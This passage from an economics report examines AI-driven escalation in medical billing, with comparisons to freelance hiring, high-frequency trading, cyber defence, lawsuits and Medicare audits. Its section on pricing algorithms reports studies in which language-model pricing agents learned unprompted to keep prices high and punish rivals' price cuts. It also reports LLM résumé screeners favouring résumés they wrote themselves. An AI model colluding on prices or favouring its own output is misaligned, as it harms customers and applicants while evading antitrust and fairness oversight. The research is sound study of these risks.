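People who never joined a private plan help pay for the excess. MedPAC estimates that the full $76 billion raises premiums for doctors' services and outpatient care by about $175 a year for each person on Medicare. If coding's share of that increase is proportional, it costs each person about $50 a year.

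The insurance industry disputes these estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by Medicare's own staff that put the difference at 1.5 to 2 percent, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10 percent. KFF points out that the staff calculated what the difference would have been in 2022 under a newer payment formula. MedPAC's estimate under that formula is 4 percent, for 2026. Coding intensity usually grows over time, so the staff's estimate for 2022 and MedPAC's for 2026 could both be right.

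A better objection is that MedPAC assumes people of the same age, sex and Medicaid status are equally ill on average in both programs. If private plans attract sicker people, MedPAC will mistake some real illness for coding. Laboratory data and medical records offer a partial check. Using them, a study by Oseran and colleagues that MedPAC cites found that diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. In the data that determine payment, however, another study found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare and moderate kidney disease 56 percent more often. Medicare overpays whether private plans report too much or traditional Medicare reports too little.

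Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, found that people have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher in a private plan than they would in traditional Medicare. Comparing the two programs' members directly would have confused differences in coding with differences in health, so they used county data. If 10 of a county's 100 people switch to private plans, the county as a whole is no sicker. If its average risk score still rises by 1 percent, those 10 people's scores must have risen by about 10 percent.

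Geruso and Layton also found that coding intensity was higher where insurers and providers were more closely integrated. This is the best evidence that the two sides add more diagnoses when their interests align. But the finding predates AI scribes, and aligned interests can explain it without either side restraining itself for fear of the other.

AI may have made such coding cheaper, but any effect from AI isn't visible in the national figures. Coding's effect on payments fell from 10 percent in 2023 to a projected 4 percent in 2026, mainly because Medicare changed its formula. MedPAC reports that risk scores have grown more slowly in recent years. But its latest risk scores are from 2024, so they would predate most of the recent spread of AI.

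### When higher claims let an insurer earn more

In private insurance, a rule meant to limit profits could give insurers a reason to tolerate high bills. Insurers must spend a minimum share of premiums, called the medical loss ratio, on medical care and improving its quality. The minimum is 85 percent for large employers' plans and 80 percent for small employers and individuals (McGough, Ortaliza and Cox, *2026 Medical Loss Ratio Rebates*, 2026). An insurer that falls short must refund the difference.

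At 85 percent, an insurer with $850 in claims can charge at most $1,000 and keep $150 for administration and profit. If hospitals bill 10 percent more, claims rise to $935, and the insurer can charge $1,100 and keep $165, which is $15 more than before.

That works only if customers accept nearly the whole increase.

| Premium after claims rise to $935 | Insurer keeps | Change from $150 |
|---|---|---|
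| $1,000 | $65 | −$85 |
| $1,050 | $115 | −$35 |
| $1,085 | $150 | None |
| $1,100 | $165 | +$15 |

A rival that holds its claims at $850 can still offer the policy for $1,000 and take the first insurer's customers, although the rule prevents it from keeping a larger margin per customer. Competition protects employers less if AI raises coding at every hospital, because every insurer's claims then rise, but an insurer that challenges bills more effectively than its rivals can still undercut them.

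The rule also matters only to insurers near the minimum. McGough and colleagues report that loss ratios in 2025 averaged 93 percent for individual policies, 87 percent for small employers and 91 percent for large ones. These ratios exclude spending on quality, which would raise them. An insurer at 91 percent already charges less than the rule allows, so the rule isn't holding its premium down. Some insurers do fall below the minimum. Insurers expected to owe about $759 million in refunds in 2026, based on three years of results.

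An insurer below the minimum has a reason to be lax about claims even if it can't raise its premium. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018), in *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, give the example of an insurer that collects $100 for individual policies and spends $79 on care. It has to refund $1, which leaves it $20. If claims rise to $80, it owes no refund and still keeps $20. So it gains nothing by disputing that last dollar, and it would have to pay for the dispute.

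The evidence supports this version better than the one with rising premiums. Cicala and colleagues used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers that had been below the minimum with others that already met it. After the rule took effect in 2011, claims at the first group rose by about 7 percent in the individual market and about 2 percent in employer plans, though the second estimate is imprecise. Premiums barely changed in either market.

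Cicala and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase paid for more care, better coverage or higher prices. Other rules changed at about the same time, although the comparison removes changes that affected both groups equally. The study shows that insurers respond to the rule, but not that they have reached an understanding with hospitals. It also ended long before either side had generative AI.

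#### Employers that pay the bills themselves

The loss-ratio rule doesn't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. Such plans cover 71 percent of workers with employer coverage, and 85 percent of those at larger firms, according to KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026). If the insurer gets a flat fee of $40 a month per worker, an inflated hospital bill doesn't change its income. The insurer may not try very hard to stop the bill, but it also makes no profit from it to share with the hospital.

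A large employer can replace an administrator that lets costs rise. In the survey, 16 percent of large firms said they had changed their insurer or administrator in response to projected cost increases. But 44 percent had raised workers' share of the premium, so the people who pay may not be the ones who choose the insurer.

Employers may also have trouble seeing what they're paying for. In the same survey, 70 percent of large firms agreed they could get enough information on workers' use of care by type of provider. But they couldn't tell from a report showing more hospital spending whether patients were sicker or hospitals had added diagnoses.

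So far, the evidence suggests there is no truce in private insurance. Only 2 percent of large firms said their plan required prior authorization for fewer services than a year earlier, while 7 percent said it was required for more. Cigna and Aetna have been cutting payments automatically. An insurer could still be lenient where that is profitable, and researchers could test this by comparing its plans. If the loss-ratio rule encourages a truce, the insurer should challenge fewer of the same hospital's bills in markets where its loss ratio is below the minimum than in markets where it is well above.

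AI agents might also learn to exploit a third party without either company planning it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on online markets, in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that took advantage of biases in customers' shopping agents. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion". The same could happen in billing only if the review agent's score improved when claims rose. An agent rewarded for avoiding payments, as insurers' tools usually would be, has the opposite incentive.

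### How pricing algorithms learn to punish price cuts

Collusion is easier to explain between rivals on the same side of a market. Two hospitals can both gain from higher prices, and two insurers from paying doctors less. Most research on collusion between algorithms concerns rival sellers.

Suppose two pharmacies sell the same drug. Each earns $120 a day if both charge a high price and $70 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns $180 and the other earns $40. Over three days, a pharmacy earns $360 if both keep their prices high. If it cuts its price on the first day only and its rival ignores the cut, it earns $420. But if the cut leads both to charge the low price for the next two days, it earns $320.

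Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that a simple algorithm, Q-learning, can discover this for itself. Q-learning keeps a table with a score for each price it could charge in each situation, where the situation includes the prices both sellers charged last time. At first it tries prices more or less at random. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the next situation).

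Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives later profits. A price cut scores well at first because it earns $180. But the rival's algorithm is also learning, and it learns to match the cut, which earns it $70, rather than keep its own price high, which earns it $40. The situation after a cut therefore gets a low score, which the δ term passes back to the cut itself. Eventually both algorithms keep prices high. If one cuts its price, the other punishes it with low prices for several rounds, and then both gradually return to the high price.

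Nobody tells the algorithms to collude, and they can communicate only through prices. But they take a long time to train, so a hospital that changes its prices once a year could not wait for one to learn. A competitor who understands the algorithm can also exploit it.

#### Language models don't need the training

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models, which already have a great deal of business knowledge. Two firms each delegated pricing to a separate model, with plain instructions to maximize long-term profit. The models received past prices and their own sales but were not told how demand depended on price. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also a machine.

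The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the firm cared about long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn.

Fish and colleagues also tested why this happened. The models' written reasoning often mentioned avoiding a price war, but a model might write that without acting on it. So they rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that this reasoning influenced its pricing.

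The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same pattern with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the first version, so better models have not eliminated the problem so far. It also reports the pattern in auctions as well as ordinary pricing.

#### Does it survive outside the laboratory?

Real competitors use different software and have different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether agents that differ in these ways still keep prices high, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to care only about the present.

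| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, but one sees less market data | 7% |
| Two patient, one larger model and one smaller | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

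Patience matters here for the same reason as in the monthly truce between a hospital and an insurer. If a single price cut starts a permanent price war between the two pharmacies, keeping the high price is more profitable only for a pharmacy that values tomorrow's dollar at at least about 55 cents today (δ ≥ 0.55). A pharmacy that values it at only 30 cents will cut its price now, so a patient rival can't count on it to cooperate. The pharmacies also need price data, because a seller that can't see its rival's price can't tell whether its sales fell because of a price cut or a slow day.

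When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices ended up almost as high as between equal models. One insurer having a better model than its competitor would therefore not by itself protect customers.

The two papers disagree about what happens when firms use different kinds of pricing agents. Fish and colleagues found that their result still held, while Keppo and colleagues found that a language model and a Q-learning algorithm never settled into stable collusion. The difference may depend on which agents each team paired, so variety among vendors may not always protect buyers. Having more competitors looks like a better safeguard, although Keppo and colleagues found higher prices with three agents than with two.

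Language models may also collude on things other than price. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by models with a lasting memory divided several product markets between them without communicating directly. Agents that can communicate sometimes try to collude openly. In the simulated vending-machine markets described earlier, about 70 of the 2,583 emails involved collusion, which was about 21 percent of the flagged emails. An auditor could at least read these emails.

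There is some evidence from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The gas station result is better evidence of reduced competition, because firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy AI in the first place.

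No study has found pricing agents learning to collude in health care. Hospitals and insurers usually agree on prices for a year or more, which makes it hard for a rival to punish a price cut quickly. The risk of collusion would grow if agents renegotiated prices often. American hospitals must now publish their negotiated prices, which helps patients and employers compare them but also helps rivals watch one another.

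### When rivals use the same vendor

Competitors can coordinate without clever agents if they all send their data to one company and follow its advice. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The plaintiffs alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, and that the software used this information to help them keep rents high.

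In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which did not admit wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. Keppo and colleagues say their experiment on unequal data supports the theory behind the case. The support is only partial, because they took information away from one agent, while the settlement restricts what the software can use for every landlord.

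The case against MultiPlan, now called Claritev, involves health insurers, which use the company to decide how much to pay doctors and hospitals that have no contract with them. Suppose a surgeon outside an insurer's network charges $1,000. If one insurer offers $300 and its competitors pay $600, the surgeon may turn away the first insurer's patients. If all the insurers follow the same recommendation of $300, the surgeon can't get more by treating other insurers' patients instead.

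Doctors and hospitals accuse MultiPlan and large insurers of working together to hold down these payments using MultiPlan's tools, which the companies deny. In June 2025 a federal judge in Illinois allowed most of the claims to proceed. He had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the insurers colluded. They might all use MultiPlan because it is cheaper than building their own system, and similar data could lead to similar payments.

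This would be collusion among insurers against providers rather than a truce with them. It could intensify the fight, because hospitals that receive less have more reason to appeal or to bill more elsewhere. Lower payments might reduce premiums, but patients sometimes owe the part of the bill the insurer refuses to pay.

American antitrust law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but it usually permits high prices that competitors reach independently. In the RealPage and MultiPlan cases, lawyers can look for an agreement in contracts, data feeds and messages between people. Two separate pricing agents that learned to punish price cuts might leave no such evidence. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A company that can't explain its pricing software may struggle to defend itself,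 but prosecutors would still have to show that there was an agreement.

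## Does the same pattern appear outside health care?

Parts of the pattern do. Job applicants have used AI to send far more applications, and employers have responded to the increase in AI-written letters mostly by giving them less attention. Lawsuits by people without lawyers have risen sharply since ChatGPT came out. Share trading is the only field outside health care where researchers have both observed rivals racing and estimated what is at stake, and that race began long before generative AI.

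### Job applications

A tailored cover letter used to be a sign that an applicant suited the job, because unsuited applicants rarely took the trouble to write one. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested whether this is still true on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored a large share of the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job post.

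| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last row shows the price cut that would have improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as a letter one standard deviation better did. The row understates the decline because scores now vary more, so a standard deviation covers more points. The equivalent price cut per point fell from about $9.20 to $3.30.

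Applicants spent about a quarter less time on each letter, but their combined time per job rose from about 43 minutes before ChatGPT to about 68 minutes after. These totals come from multiplying the first two rows, and they are rough because Galdin and Silbert could time only about 70 percent of applications. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so they passed over most of the extra ones.

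Job applications also grew on LinkedIn, which reported a 45 percent rise in a year, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025).

Cui and colleagues also studied Freelancer.com, which launched a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The tool most helped workers whose letters had been the least tailored. In the contest model, this kind of tool makes a document less useful as evidence. Within a month, employers started giving less weight to tailored letters. Over the five months studied, the link between tailoring and getting a reply weakened by 52 percent, while the link between a worker's reputation on the site and getting a reply strengthened by 22 percent. Total hiring and wages did not detectably change.

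So employers moved to evidence that was harder to fake, which hurts newcomers who have no work history. That evidence may also be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other details employers can see explain only about 3 percent of the differences in workers' ability. In their simulation of a market where letters carry no information about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The total benefit to workers and employers falls by only 1 percent, partly because nobody spends time on letters.

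Some employers use AI to screen applicants, and the screening models can favor résumés they wrote themselves. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When used as judges, most of the models preferred their own version to the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or adding votes from smaller models, cut the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

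The models date from around 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. If the bias persists, an applicant would gain more from finding out which model the employer uses than from writing a better résumé. A hospital might similarly win more appeals by drafting them with the insurer's model, but nobody has tested this.

### Share trading

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a fund at £10.00. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and the fund is now worth £10.01. The firm rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. Everyone has the same information, and the exchange handles messages in the order they arrive, so the fastest firm wins.

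High-frequency traders race each other to buy or cancel the same orders, but ordinary trading records show only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also covers the failed attempts, because it uses every message sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015. Each of the 100 largest companies' shares had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and the winner was typically ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of the volume traded.

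The races add about 0.5 basis points to the cost of trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets, though they extrapolate this from a short period in London.

Firms compete for that $5 billion, most of which is a transfer from those who offer to trade to those who are fastest. The waste is what firms spend on microwave links, special hardware and engineers to win it, and the study didn't measure that spending.

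Trading firms once measured their speed races in thousandths of a second and now measure them in millionths or even billionths. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), more competition between fast firms raised the speed needed to earn the profits without eliminating them. Six firms won 82 percent of the London races, so most of the market seems to have stopped competing on speed.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research finding that early algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. But it is hard to see what an investor gains when a price adjusts ten millionths of a second sooner. Investment in automation can therefore be useful at first and become wasteful as both sides keep adding to it.

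#### Batch auctions

Budish and two other economists proposed ending the race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them all as simultaneous and trades them at a single price. Being a microsecond faster would then gain a firm almost nothing. In the example, the firm with the outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it. If it didn't, the other firms would have to outbid one another, which would push the price toward £10.01.

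Major exchanges have not adopted the idea. One reason may be that they profit from the race by selling fast data feeds and space next to their own computers. Freelancer.com is in a similar position. It could limit applications more tightly, but it includes its AI letter writer in paid memberships.

Batch auctions also have a drawback, because no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge cites a study of Taiwan, which switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. After the switch, trading in small and medium-sized companies became cheaper and prices more accurate, although individual investors in smaller companies lost more. But Taiwan is weak evidence against very short batches. By 2014 its auctions were five seconds apart, about 500,000 times the typical winning margin in London. An interval of a hundredth of a second would still be about 1,000 times that margin.

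European exchanges run batch auctions alongside continuous trading. But regulators found that 99.9 percent of the orders in these auctions used prices copied from elsewhere, so the auctions show little about what would happen if a whole market switched to batch trading.

### Cyberattacks

A company that installs better defenses gives attackers more reason to study how to beat them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to the contest model. In a simplified version,

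chance of a breach = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)].

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and d is how much AI the defender uses. The attacker's AI raises h, the strength of attacks, and lowers δ, the protection the defender gets from each unit of d.

Suppose q₀ is 20 percent and the defender uses two units of AI. If the attacker uses no AI, h and δ both equal 1. The attacker's AI raises h to 1.7 and cuts δ to 0.67.

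| Who uses AI | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Defender only | 8% |
| Both | 15% |
| Attacker only | 30% |

The defender loses more than half of its gain once the attacker responds, but it would be much worse off without the defense.

Bono measures each side's advantage by comparing how much one more unit of attack raises the risk with how much one more unit of defense lowers it. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. With numbers that fit the table, and before the attacker has responded, the ratio is

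0.5 + 0.75d.

The defender starts with a two-to-one advantage, loses it after investing two thirds of a unit, and faces a two-to-one disadvantage after investing two units. Two thirds of that increase in the ratio comes from ordinary diminishing returns, which would occur even if attackers never learned to weaken the defense. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the investment was a mistake, since the risk of a breach still fell.

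Bono proves that the race settles at the same level of spending from any starting point, provided the attacker's AI doesn't erode the defense too quickly. That level can still be high for both sides.

Sharing warnings can matter more than buying better tools. Suppose a security team of fixed size protects ten systems instead of one. The starting ratio rises from 0.5 to 5 if a warning in one system doesn't help the others, but stays at 0.5 if every warning helps everywhere. Bono argues that companies therefore spend too much on their own defenses and too little on sharing warnings with other companies, because their own defenses partly divert attackers to someone else. This argument is informal and not a result of the model.

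Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, distinguish detecting attacks from removing what attackers could exploit. Defenders have to keep improving detection as attackers improve, but once they remove a dangerous function, even better attackers can't exploit it. Both papers are theoretical and neither measures actual breaches, so they show only how a defender's advantage could erode.

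### Lawsuits and workplace claims

Many more plaintiffs in American federal courts now represent themselves. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterward. The share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about 3 points a year after it. The number of cases filed by these plaintiffs grew 55 percent, while the number filed by lawyers fell slightly.

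The timing is consistent with AI causing the growth but doesn't prove it. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in civil rights and similar complaints, and flagged a net 13.9 percent of those that plaintiffs wrote without a court form. Growth of 55 percent means that about 35 percent of the later cases were additional. AI-written complaints would therefore explain less than half of the growth if the detector caught them all, but it probably misses complaints that people edited or wrote with only some AI help.

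The best evidence that AI increases filings by making complaints easier to write comes from comparing federal courts with California's small claims courts, where lawyers are not allowed to appear and the plaintiff fills in a one-page form. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found no rise in small claims filings, while federal cases involving a self-represented party grew 86 percent between 2022 and 2025. Small claims differ from federal cases in other ways too, such as the amounts at stake, but this is the difference one would expect if easier writing is the cause.

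Filings increased, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints flagged as AI-written, compared with 53.6 percent of similar unflagged ones, even though the flagged complaints cited more legal authorities. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so AI itself may not have hurt their chances. In New York's insurance appeals, by contrast, independent reviewers overturned a growing share of denials. When filing gets easier, the added cases seem to be weak in some places and strong in others, depending on which cases people had been giving up on.

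Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles unfair dismissal claims and other workplace disputes, has had a similar surge in cases. It normally received just over 30,000 a year until 2023, according to Gadens' *The impact of generative AI on the Fair Work Commission*. It received 44,075 in the year to June 2025 and almost as many in the next ten months, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. At that pace, the full year would bring about 53,000.

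The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, says "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Shannon and Rothfield (2026) report in *Drowning in dismissal claims* that early research by the commission suggests 40 to 50 percent of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI.

Growth from 30,000 to 53,000 means about 43 percent of today's cases are additional. By a rough calculation from those figures, AI caused most of that growth only if about half of the applicants who use it would not otherwise have filed. That is plausible but far from certain, since many people with a claim would use AI to write what they were going to write anyway.

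In guidance quoted by Wolters Kluwer (2026), the commission says that, besides saving typing, AI helps people file who would once have given up, and gives others confidence by assessing their prospects. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that since October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the commission, including employers, has had to disclose it and check the content.

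The Next Web adds that New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority report similar increases. None of this evidence shows how defendants responded, so the figures show more disputes but not escalation.

### Why some contests keep growing

| Contest | What the sides want | Does more effort improve the decision? | Who could stop it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
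| Freelance jobs | The same job | It used to; much less now | Employers, by ignoring letters; the website, by limiting applications | Applications doubled; employers turned to work history |
| Share trading | Profit from outdated prices | Early on, yes; hardly at all in the last microseconds | Exchanges and regulators | Firms kept getting faster; batch auctions remain rare |
| Cybersecurity | Access to a company's systems | Defense can reduce harm; attack only causes it | Neither side alone | No measured outcome; in theory, spending levels off |
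| Lawsuits and workplace claims | Compensation or a ruling | Sometimes, when a valid claim gets heard | Courts and legislators | Filings rose sharply; defendants' response unknown |
| Medical billing | Payment for care | Sometimes, when it corrects a code or a denial | The two sides by contract; regulators | Both sides automated; no study has traced a full round |

The race in trading has lasted because a firm that posts prices can't ignore it. If the firm stays slow while its rivals speed up, it loses money on every outdated price, and a new chance to profit from one appears about once a minute. Employers could ignore the letters, and largely did, but judges and tribunals can't ignore filings in the same way. Filings that take little effort to write therefore add to their workload, even when most of the extra cases fail.

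Contests seem to grow whether or not the extra effort improves decisions. Traders kept investing in speed long after more of it had stopped being useful to anyone else. But there is more reason to stop a contest when the effort doesn't improve decisions. A limit on trading speed would do investors little harm if the interval were short enough, while a limit on lawsuits could also keep out people with good claims.

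Medical billing resembles trading in that insurers can't ignore the medical record the way employers can ignore cover letters, because payment depends on what the record contains. Each new claim also brings a new sum to fight over. But insurers could give more weight to laboratory results and transfusions, as employers did with work history. Unlike anonymous traders, hospitals and insurers sign contracts with each other, so they could agree on a simpler test.

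## Do audits, disclosure and human review restrain it?

Audits have the best record of the three. When Medicare paid private firms to check hospital stays, it saved far more than the checks cost, with no sign of harm to patients. Nobody has shown that disclosure rules or human review change what providers bill or what insurers refuse. None of these tools changes the payment rules, so hospitals still earn more by billing a higher code and insurers still save by paying for a lower one.

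### Why a few audits can deter many inflated claims

An insurer can't know how sick a patient was unless it pays someone to read the chart. The economist Robert Townsend modelled this kind of problem in 1979 under the name costly state verification. One party knows the true outcome, and the other must pay to check it. In the basic model, it is better to check only the reports that the first party would profit from falsifying than to check every report. In billing, that would mean paying ordinary claims without review and reading the chart when a hospital bills for a complication.

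Random checks can cost even less. Suppose an unjustified complication brings the hospital g dollars. The insurer checks a share p of claims with complications, and when it finds an inflated one it takes back the g dollars and charges a fine of f. Inflating a claim stops being profitable when

p × (g + f) ≥ g.

In the bowel surgery example, g was $5,000. The table assumes that each check costs $200.

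| Fine, on top of repayment | Share of claims to check | Cost of checks per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $200,000 |
| $5,000 | 50% | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| $45,000 | 10% | $20,000 |

Without a fine, a hospital loses nothing by billing too high a code, because it only has to return the money if caught. The insurer therefore has to check every claim. A private insurer that lowers a code after the fact is in roughly this position.

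Fines also fall on honest hospitals when auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors check a share p of claims and wrongly reject a share e of the justified claims they check. Each rejection costs the hospital the payment g for the diagnosis plus a fine f, so an honest hospital loses p × e × (g + f) per claim on average. At the lowest audit rate that deters cheating, p × (g + f) equals g, so the loss is e × g, whatever the size of the fine. If g is $5,000 and auditors wrongly reject 5 percent of justified claims, the hospital loses an average of $250 per claim. If they reject half, as they might for a mild anemia that two doctors would define differently, it loses $2,500 and may stop recording the diagnosis.

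AI could cut the cost of a check from $200 to $20, which would let an insurer check ten times as many claims on the same budget and rely less on fines. But cheaper checks help honest hospitals only if the checks are also accurate.

The insurer also has to keep auditing after the cheating has stopped, even though audits then find almost nothing. Managers who judge the audit department by the money it recovers would see it as useless at that point.

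### What Medicare's audits achieved

*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) studies a program in which private firms read hospital charts to find unnecessary Medicare stays. The firms kept a share of the payments they corrected, which led to the backlog of appeals mentioned earlier. At the program's peak, the firms audited 4 percent of hospital admissions and reclaimed 1 percent of Medicare's payments for hospital stays.

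Each firm covered its own region, and some audited much more than others. Shi compared neighboring hospitals assigned to different firms, before and after the program expanded greatly in 2011. A one-percentage-point increase in the share of admissions audited reduced admissions by 2 percent. The reduction lasted even after the firms cut back their audits.

Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. About 90 percent of the savings came from stays that hospitals no longer billed for, and the rest from payments the auditors recovered. Policymakers had assessed the program by the recovered payments alone, which come to less than $3 per dollar spent.

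Fewer admissions could mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed. To test this, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred audits of patients whose time in the hospital crossed two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 12:10 a.m. had to wait almost a full day for the first midnight, while one who arrived at 11:50 p.m. waited ten minutes. The later arrival was therefore more likely to face an audit, despite being no less ill. Hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, by up to 25 percent for those of middling severity. Those patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Return visits are a rough measure of health and could miss slower harm, but they should pick up most of the serious cases that a hospital wrongly sent home.

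The audits cost hospitals more than they cost Medicare. For every $1,000 Medicare saved, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration, while Medicare's return implies that it spent only $34 to $42. Medicare therefore saved $4 to $5 for each dollar the two spent together. Society gains less than Medicare saves, because part of the $1,000 is a transfer from hospitals to taxpayers. If the avoided stays would have used $600 of staff time and supplies, the gain to society after subtracting both sides' spending is about $340 to $390.

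Hospitals incurred most of their costs in a single spike in 2011, and Shi attributes much of it to software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules and advises whether a stay is necessary. Hospitals that already had this software drove the reduction in after-midnight admissions. The technology helped hospitals make better decisions, and spending didn't keep climbing, although hospitals responding to increased auditing with technology looks like the start of an escalation.

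Audits of AI-assisted coding might not work as well as the audits in Shi's study. Those auditors asked whether a patient needed to be in the hospital, so a hospital had to change what it did to avoid trouble. A hospital that faces audits of its diagnoses can instead write longer justifications. But dropping an unjustified diagnosis costs a hospital only revenue, while refusing to admit someone risks missing a serious illness, so audits might change coding more readily than admissions. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

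### When audits push the problem elsewhere

Shi looked for harm to patients and found none, but a recent simulation gives a reason to keep looking. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital in which stricter audits nearly eliminated upcoding but more than doubled the selection of easy patients.

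In each round of the simulation, a random group of patients arrives, each with a true level of complexity. A coder chooses which billing category to report. Treatment teams then decide whom to accept, delay or turn away, and how much effort to spend on each patient. At the end of the round, the hospital gets paid, audits impose penalties and the teams receive bonuses. A typical run lasts 200 rounds, and the results for each setting are averages of 30 runs.

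The coder gives each possible category a score. In simplified form,

score = weight on money × extra payment − chance of audit × penalty rate × extra payment − discomfort at inflating.

Suppose a higher category pays $5,000 more, the weight on money is 0.5, the penalty rate is 3 and the discomfort is worth $500. With a 10 percent chance of an audit, the score is $2,500 − $1,500 − $500 = $500, so the coder inflates the claim. With a 20 percent chance, the score is −$1,000, so the coder reports the truth. In the simulation, when teams gave equal weight to money and health, raising the audit setting from zero to its maximum cut upcoding from 64 percent to 0.1 percent.

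The same teams also choose their patients. Suppose a complex patient costs $12,000 to treat, and the honest code pays $11,000 while an inflated one pays $13,000. A hospital that can inflate the code earns $1,000 by accepting this patient. If audits prevent that, the hospital loses $1,000 by accepting the patient and would rather give the bed to someone who is simpler to treat. Inflating the code was dishonest, but it also made up for the low payment for complex patients.

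Pressure could also lead teams to delay care. When money and health had equal weight, upcoding and refusals were lower than under strong profit pressure, but teams deferred 29 percent of complex patients and only 1 percent of simple ones. A regulator who tracked only billing and refusals would have seen an improvement and missed the deferrals.

The researchers chose the simple formulas that govern all of this behavior. Each team pursues the same mix of money, health and bonuses in all its decisions, so blocking one source of income tends to shift its behavior elsewhere. The simulation therefore shows how such a shift can happen and what an auditor should watch for, but not how large the shift would be. Wang and colleagues checked that the model reproduces the direction of nine known patterns in health care, but did not calibrate it to a real hospital. The model's auditor follows a fixed schedule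 and its providers are not AI agents, so it can't show whether two adapting systems escalate.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the hospital's rules to improve results. When the goal was profit alone, the share of inflated claims rose from 76 to 81 percent. When the goal also included the hospital's reputation and penalized bad behavior, the rewritten rules led to no upcoding, half as many refusals and 75 percent of the funds earned under the profit-only rules.

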